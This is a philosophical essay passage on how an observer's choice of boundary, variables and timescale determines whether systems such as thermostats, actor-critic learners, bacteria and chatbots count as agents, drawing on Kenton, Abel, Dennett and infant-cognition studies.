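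Whoever applies the criterion still has to decide which processes to list and how long to wait. Suppose the cell lives in a sealed pond where algae feed on its waste and produce the sugar. If the cell died, the sugar supply would still be there after an hour but not after a year. Over a year, then, the cell and the algae depend on each other, and the criterion would put both in one network. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves ask whether features of the environment that regularly depend on an agent should count as part of it.

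Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a modulation or as an ordinary interaction between variables. Kenton and colleagues face a similar difficulty in separating mechanisms from object-level variables. Ideally, Barandiaran and colleagues write, one could apply the definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables, and it would pick out the system, its environment and its norms, but they do not claim to have achieved this.

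Showing that a system meets all three conditions also would not settle whether it has the would-adapt disposition. A bacterium that always swam toward sugar by a fixed rule could meet them, but it would keep swimming toward sugar that had become poisonous. Conversely, a program that learned new policies for a goal set by its designers could have the disposition, but Barandiaran and colleagues hold that systems with only externally imposed norms are not agents.

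### The system's variables and the observer's

Horibe and Suzuki try to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it. In their view, an agent compresses its microscopic details into a few variables of its own, and these variables constrain the details. They call this compression *internal coarse-graining*. In a bacterium, for instance, biochemical networks reduce the states of many molecules to signals such as the level of a molecule called CheY-P, which constrains how the flagella move. A biologist who describes the bacterium by its position and the local sugar concentration uses different variables.

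Horibe and Suzuki identify two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state the system anticipates and the state that occurs, which the system can use to correct itself. The *external gap* is the difference between the system's dynamics and an observer's model of it "as if" it were pursuing a goal. They classify bacteria and humans as agents. They exclude a Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed mechanically, because it compresses no information, and large language models because designers optimised them to fit outside data.

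The idea of internal variables partly answers the objection that an observer has to choose the variables. An experimenter could rearrange the molecules in a bacterium while keeping its CheY-P level constant. If the flagella moved as before, that would be evidence that the rearrangement makes no difference to the bacterium itself, and the experimenter would have discovered the relevant variable rather than chosen it. Horibe and Suzuki concede, though, that the information-theoretic measures they recommend are external evaluations.

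The external gap is harder to establish without an observer. Horibe and Suzuki report that the biochemical network with which *E. coli* follows chemical gradients is mathematically equivalent to an optimal model of the task, so there may be no visible gap in normal conditions. They propose changing the conditions to see whether the bacterium reorganises itself in ways that no fixed "as if" model could capture. But McGregor and colleagues' theorem implies that a deterministic bacterium would fit some "as if" model however it reorganised itself, so the gap could appear only if someone ruled out the contrived models.

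Horibe and Suzuki add that even a perfect match would not show that a system is an agent, because an agent must generate its own constraints rather than have a designer impose them. Where the constraints came from doesn't depend on who is watching, but a changed-effect test wouldn't reveal it. Two controllers might learn equally well when a vent's effects reversed, one because engineers had trained it to and the other because its own survival depended on the temperature. Both would have the would-adapt disposition, but Horibe and Suzuki would count at most the second as an agent.

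## How does the observer's frame change what counts as an agent?

Before testing a system for agency, an observer has to decide where the system ends, which variables describe it, what could count as its goal, how long to wait and which changes matter. These choices make up the observer's *frame*. Two people can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because their frames differ.

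### The thermostat and its designers

If someone replaces a heater with a cooling unit, a thermostat that switched the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 22 will start cooling the room when it is already cold. A thermostat suited to the new unit would switch it on at 22 and off at 19, but the old one has no way to make that change itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

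Whether this larger system adapts depends on when the change happens. If the designers know about the cooling unit before they design the thermostat, they can write the right rule. If someone installs the unit after the thermostat is on the wall, the designers have to hear of the problem and send out a correction, which might take months. A householder who knew how to rewire the thermostat could fix it in ten minutes, so the answer also depends on whether the system's boundary includes the householder or only the designers.

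The same goes for a trained program and its training process. Imagine a program that can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward nine times in ten, and the right one time in ten. The program learns by trial and error to press left, and its developers then freeze the policy. If the buttons swap roles, the frozen program keeps pressing left, and its success rate falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. If the developers resumed training, the program would learn to press right. Suppose retraining takes a week, and the designers and the householder both find out about the changes.

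| What the boundary includes | Adapts within an hour? | Adapts within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Thermostat and householder | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat and designers | No | Yes |
| Trained policy | No | No |
| Trained policy and training process | No | Yes |

The rows are consistent because each describes a different system. Whether this thermostat is an agent depends on which row is meant and how long the observer waits. Some biological theories make the waiting time explicit. Because the structures that hold an organism together act, decay and regrow at different rates, *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes that claims about agency should always state their timescale.

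### Leaving out a variable

The choice of variables can change what counts as an agent even when the boundary stays the same. Kenton and colleagues point out that their algorithms label a utility's direct causes as utilities if the modeller leaves out that utility, and label a decision's direct effects as decisions if the modeller leaves out that decision.

Suppose a modeller of the mouse on the ice records the mouse's choice and its new position but not the cheese, which is nearly always on the right. When the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side, the mouse changes its choice. This model contains no later effects of the mouse's position that could explain the change, so the algorithms classify being on the right as something the mouse values for its own sake. In a model that includes the cheese, being on the right is only a means of getting it. If someone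 later moved the cheese, the first modeller would see the mouse's preferred square change for no apparent reason.

Kenton and colleagues give an example involving a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. In the example, people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the designer knows this. Three modellers who choose different variables reach different conclusions about what counts as an agent.

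| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable. The designer draws a blueprint to get correct readings, somebody makes the thermometer to get correct readings, and the designer draws the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. In the first model, the mechanism of "thermometer" is how a blueprint becomes a thermometer, which the change of scale does not affect. In the second, it is which thermometers get made, and the change of scale does affect that. A fourth modeller who recorded only the thermometer would find no agent, because the algorithms identify an agent by how one mechanism responds to another, and this model has only one mechanism.

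Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and change each one, its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. These rules eliminate carelessly built models, but all three models in the table could satisfy them.

### Two agents or one?

A less detailed description can make two agents count as one. Learning programs often have two parts, a *critic* that forecasts the reward for each available action and an *actor* that uses the forecasts to pick one. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's utility is Y, the critic's forecast for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when that forecast is exactly right.

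Suppose the reward is 2 for going left and 5 for going right, and the critic forecasts both correctly. The actor goes right, and the critic's utility is 0. An experimenter then swaps the rewards but holds the forecasts fixed. The actor still goes right because it responds only to the forecasts, and the critic's utility falls to −(2 − 5)² = −9. Once the critic can learn again, its forecasts change to 5 for left and 2 for right, and the actor goes left. The critic's policy responds directly to the rewards and the actor's policy responds to the critic's, so the algorithms find two agents with different utilities.

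Another modeller might record only the action, the state it leads to and the reward. This model leaves out the forecasts, so they aren't held fixed, and changing the rewards changes the action. The algorithms then find a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this an accurate but less detailed description of the same program.

The simpler description can still fail. Suppose the rewards are again 2 for left and 5 for right, but the critic forecasts 2 for left and 1 for right. The actor goes left and earns 2, as forecast, so the critic gets no error signal to correct its forecast for right. The critic and the actor each get the highest utility they can given what the other is doing, but the program as a whole pursues reward poorly. Predicting this requires the model with two agents.

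The choice of variables allows more than one good description of a system, but some descriptions are misleading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether one could trust diagrams of incentives, because it seemed reasonable to draw an actor-critic program with the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its surroundings. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the program is not trying to influence the state or the reward, when in practice it is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues reply that their algorithms would not produce this diagram, because experiments show that the actor adapts too.

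### The argument that agency always depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency must be measured relative to a frame. They start from the account by Barandiaran and colleagues, in which living things set their own boundaries and norms. They divide it into four requirements: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that each requirement depends on a choice that the system does not determine.

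For the boundary, they recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also mention a program that uses a random-number generator, for example to go left whenever the number is below one half. The program's policy is random if the generator is inside the boundary, but deterministic if the generator is outside, because the number is then an input. Moving the generator across the boundary therefore changes which half of the theorem by McGregor and colleagues applies. Under that theorem, every deterministic policy is uniquely best for some goal in some environment, while a random one never is if all policies are available.

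The source of an action can be just as hard to identify. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their causal method for making this distinction depends on the choice of variables, as Abel and colleagues also note. They add that even a broken thermostat stuck at a setting of 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. An observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

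The argument about adaptation comes from the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. A thermostat adapts to the temperature of the room but not to a reversed heater. A program that follows a fixed rule changes its output whenever its input changes. One could call that adaptation, or say the program doesn't adapt because its rule stays the same. Similarly, whether the firm in the pricing example adapts depends on whether customers' sensitivity to price is one of its inputs.

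The would-adapt definition partly answers Zadeh by specifying that the relevant changes are those in what the system's actions bring about. Someone still has to say how those changes occur. For example, a rock might swell in hot weather at the same rate as the metal pipe it blocks. An observer who saw the pipe widen only in hot weather would find that the rock always grew to fit it. If an experimenter widened the pipe while keeping the temperature steady, the rock would stay the same size, which would show that it adapts to heat rather than to the pipe.

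Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they offer neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They conclude that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, but they support this with weaker claims about "nearly all" agents, "many" systems, or the existence of some cases in which two plausible frames give different results. Such cases show that frames can matter, but not that the verdict varies for every system.

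A question can also require a frame without having a different answer in each one. Most adults would change what they do if they learned that their actions had different effects. This holds whether or not one counts their clothes as part of them, and whether one waits an hour or a year. A rock by itself does not adapt in any of these frames. One could reverse the verdict on the adult, for instance by waiting only a hundredth of a second, but few people would think that a sensible way to look for agents. The thermostat is a much better example for Abel and colleagues than the adult or the rock.

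### Relative to a frame, but arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. Velocity depends on a frame too. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train passes a station at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, because everyone who measures from the platform gets 31, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Some facts are the same in both frames, such as how quickly the passenger is catching up with a trolley further down the aisle.

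Agency resembles velocity in the first respect, because whether the thermostat adapts is a matter of fact once someone has specified the thermostat, the reversed heater and a wait of one hour. But unlike velocity, agency has no formula for converting verdicts between frames. The passenger's velocity relative to the platform follows from two numbers, whereas we cannot infer whether the thermostat's designers would respond from the fact that the thermostat does not adapt by itself. We would need to know more about the designers.

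The comparison with motion also fails because some frames for agency are better than others, which favours a less sceptical view. The laws of motion hold equally well on a steadily moving train and on the platform. But the diagram with the critic as the only agent leads to false conclusions about the program, while the diagram with two agents does not.

"Arbitrary" can mean that the system alone does not settle the choice, or that there is no good reason to prefer one option over another. Abel and colleagues' argument supports at most the first meaning. They seem to reject the second, because they suggest that researchers might choose frames based on how well those frames predict or explain what a system does, and they call for more work on such principles.

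*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative but denies that this makes it an arbitrary effect of the observer. Its definition requires first specifying how finely to describe the system, what to measure outside it, how far ahead to look, and how the system maintains itself. The system is then an agent if it can keep itself within safe limits, its description stays stable for long enough, and its available actions make a difference to what is measured outside it. Comparisons are meaningful only if these specifications stay the same.

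Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute and we record the temperature to the nearest five degrees. If the room starts at 20 degrees, switching the heater on doesn't change our record after one minute, but it does after ten. The heater warms the air at the same rate throughout, but we detect this only if we measure finely enough or wait long enough.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked how something could depend on an observer's point of view and still be real. He considered a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form what looks like a row of black bars. Transmitting the picture by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are the wrong colour, one can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full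 list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and nine dots are wrong. Giving the location of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so the whole description needs roughly 140 bits instead of 900. If a quarter of the dots were wrong, recording the exceptions as efficiently as possible would take about 730 bits, and the total of 780 would still be a small saving. If each dot were as likely to be wrong as right, the rule would save no bits, and by Dennett's standard there would be no pattern.

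An observer's abilities affect which patterns they notice. If we wrote the same dots as a string of letters and digits, most people would see no pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, builds on this idea and describes Dennett's patterns as objective because they depend on mathematical facts about how far one can compress the data.

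Dennett also allowed that two observers could find different patterns in the same data and both be right. His characters Jones and Brown bet on what will come next. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. If each bet wins or loses a dollar, and Jones is right 70 per cent of the time and Brown 90 per cent, Jones gains an average of 40 cents a bet and Brown 80. But if Jones's quicker method lets him place 300 bets while Brown places 100, Jones earns $120 and Brown $80. Neither pattern is an illusion, since both men make money by betting on what it predicts.

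The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this understated how much interpretations can disagree. Two observers with different interpretations of a woman could both predict her behaviour well for years and still disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster tonight. If each is right some of the time when they disagree, and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett held that no deeper fact makes one interpretation correct and that the choice is up to the observer. He was not as tolerant of astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events, and remarked that people have got rich by selling those patterns to others but never by betting on them.

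Dennett's view fits the actor and critic well. One modeller sees a single agent that pursues reward, and another sees two agents with different utilities. Both can predict what the program will do, the first with less effort and the second with fewer errors. A modeller who assumed that the actor wanted to finish on a prime-numbered move would predict less well, unless its moves happened to follow that pattern.

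### Choosing a frame by what it predicts

Predictive success seems a good way to choose a frame, provided we say what we want to predict. Suppose someone has reversed the heater in each of 100 houses. On the first evening, all 100 thermostats keep their units running in cold rooms. A year later, the manufacturer has replaced 80 of them. An observer who considers only the original rule predicts every house correctly on the first evening but only 20 a year later. An observer who includes the manufacturer can predict well on both dates, but has to know something about customer complaints and product schedules.

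The thermostat alone is therefore the better frame for someone who wants to know whether the pipes will freeze tonight, and the larger system is better for someone planning next winter. Predictive gain does not make one frame correct for every purpose, but it does limit the observer's choice, because a frame can serve its intended purpose badly.

The test of predictive gain is also hard for simple systems to pass. Describing the thermostat as wanting a room between 19 and 22 degrees correctly predicts that it will switch the heater on when the room gets cold. But the rule "on at 19, off at 22" predicts this just as well. It also predicts the mistake the thermostat makes after the heater is reversed, which a thermostat that understood its situation would avoid. By this standard, there is little reason to treat the thermostat by itself as an agent.

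A frame can also fit the data by chance. As McAllister notes, Dennett recognised the need to separate real patterns from spurious ones, which reflect nothing in the world. If 512 people each toss a fair coin ten times, on average one of them will get heads and tails in perfect alternation. "Alternating" briefly describes that person's record but doesn't help predict the eleventh toss. Similarly, an observer who tries many boundaries, variables and timescales on one record will probably find a frame in which almost anything looks like an agent. The observer can guard against this by choosing the frame using some of the data and testing it on the rest, or better, on an intervention that nobody has tried yet.

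### Agreement between observers

Another way to choose is to trust verdicts that don't depend on who is observing. Beim Graben takes this idea from physics, where a law is objective if every competent observer who repeats the experiment gets the same result. He uses it to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that only seem to, like the swimming magnetic snakes. On his account, a real believer must be able to take the intentional stance toward itself. If A can predict B by treating B as rational, B must be able to predict A the same way. If A can do this with B, and B with C, then A must be able to do it with C.

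The snakes fail this test because they don't interpret anyone. Any creature that acts for goals but can't interpret others also fails, and that may include many animals. The requirement fits beim Graben's question about real believers better than the question of what would adapt, because a mouse can follow the cheese when someone moves it without interpreting that person.

A weaker requirement is that different observers should reach the same verdict about the system, whether or not the system can interpret them. This works well when they choose their frames independently. If people who draw different boundaries and wait for different lengths of time all conclude that a rock does not adapt, the verdict probably doesn't depend on any one of those choices. But observers sometimes disagree only because they use different standards. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026)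 divides agency into four levels and notes that researchers disagree about which level deserves the name, and that discussions of morality and free will usually assume the highest. This kind of dispute can continue even when everyone agrees about what the system would do.

Agreement among observers is weaker evidence when they share a frame they didn't choose. Experiments with infants suggest that people begin to share such a frame very early in life.

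### What infants expect of a moving circle

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, studied whether one-year-olds expect a moving object to change its path when circumstances change. The infants watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers repeated the scene until the infants were used to it, then removed the rectangle. In one version of the new scene, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

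Infants tend to look longer at something that surprises them. These infants looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path, even though they had never seen the circle take the straight path, so they seem to have noticed more than what was visually new. Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report the same result for nine-month-olds. They explain it by a *principle of rational action*, according to which an action makes sense if it is the best way to reach a goal in the circumstances. The jump was the shortest way around the rectangle, but once the rectangle was gone, the straight path was shorter.

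The infants seem to have applied something like Fulda's first conditional, that if the goal had required different means, the system would have used them. This is close to the would-adapt disposition but not the same, because a fixed policy of jumping over obstacles and otherwise going straight would produce the behavior the infants expected. Researchers could come closer to a changed-effect test by animating a version of Hershberger's runway in which the large circle retreats whenever the small one moves toward it. If infants expected the small circle to try moving away instead, they would be expecting it to change its policy.

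The circle in the animation had no disposition to do any of this. It moved as the researchers had programmed it, and would have kept jumping over empty space forever if they hadn't changed the program. That isn't true of the circle and its programmers taken together, since the programmers could have given the circle a different path, much as designers could have given a thermostat a different rule. The infants presumably knew nothing about programmers, and treated the circle itself as having the goal.

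In a later study, Csibra, Gergely and two colleagues removed all cues that made the circle look alive, such as seeming to move by itself, and infants still reacted in the same way. They were apparently responding to how the path related to the obstacle and the end point. A viewer can see that relation in a film of something that could never adapt, so even a strong and widely shared impression of agency is poor evidence that the thing on the screen has the would-adapt disposition.

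Csibra and Gergely also doubt that the infants were thinking about the circle's mind. One can say that a chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side" or "because it wanted to be on the other side", and only the second explanation mentions a mental state. Csibra and Gergely propose that infants start with the first kind, which needs only an action, an end and the physical obstacles, and later add beliefs and desires to make sense of mistakes and pretence. They admit that their results are also compatible with infants attributing desires from the start. They suggest a test to separate the two views, which nobody had run when they wrote, using children with autism, who often have difficulty with tasks about other people's beliefs. If these children also expected the circle to take the straight path, that would suggest that people can attribute goals without attributing mental states.

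### Who is treated as an agent?

Some social scientists think that attributions like these are all there is to study. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency comes from social interaction and is not a property that an individual has in some quantity. In their view, whether something counts as an agent can change with the observer and the legal or social setting. They cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as something like an agent and others did not. They recommend asking when people start to treat AI systems as agents that can be held to account.

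People use the word "agency" both in studies of attribution, which examine when people regard something as an agent, and in changed-effect tests, which check whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. These are separate questions. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent can still watch the same test and see whether it changes its policy. Everyone could also agree to hold a company's chatbot responsible for a mistake even though its policy was frozen and it could not learn from the blame.

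Timaite and Castelle's strongest argument is that when companies describe their AI models as increasingly agentic, the description can shift blame from the companies to the models. Where the observer draws the agent's boundary can also shift blame. Suppose a frozen program keeps pressing the wrong button after the buttons have swapped roles. A boundary around only the program contains nothing that could have adapted, whereas one that includes the training process also includes the developers, who could have retrained the program but did not.
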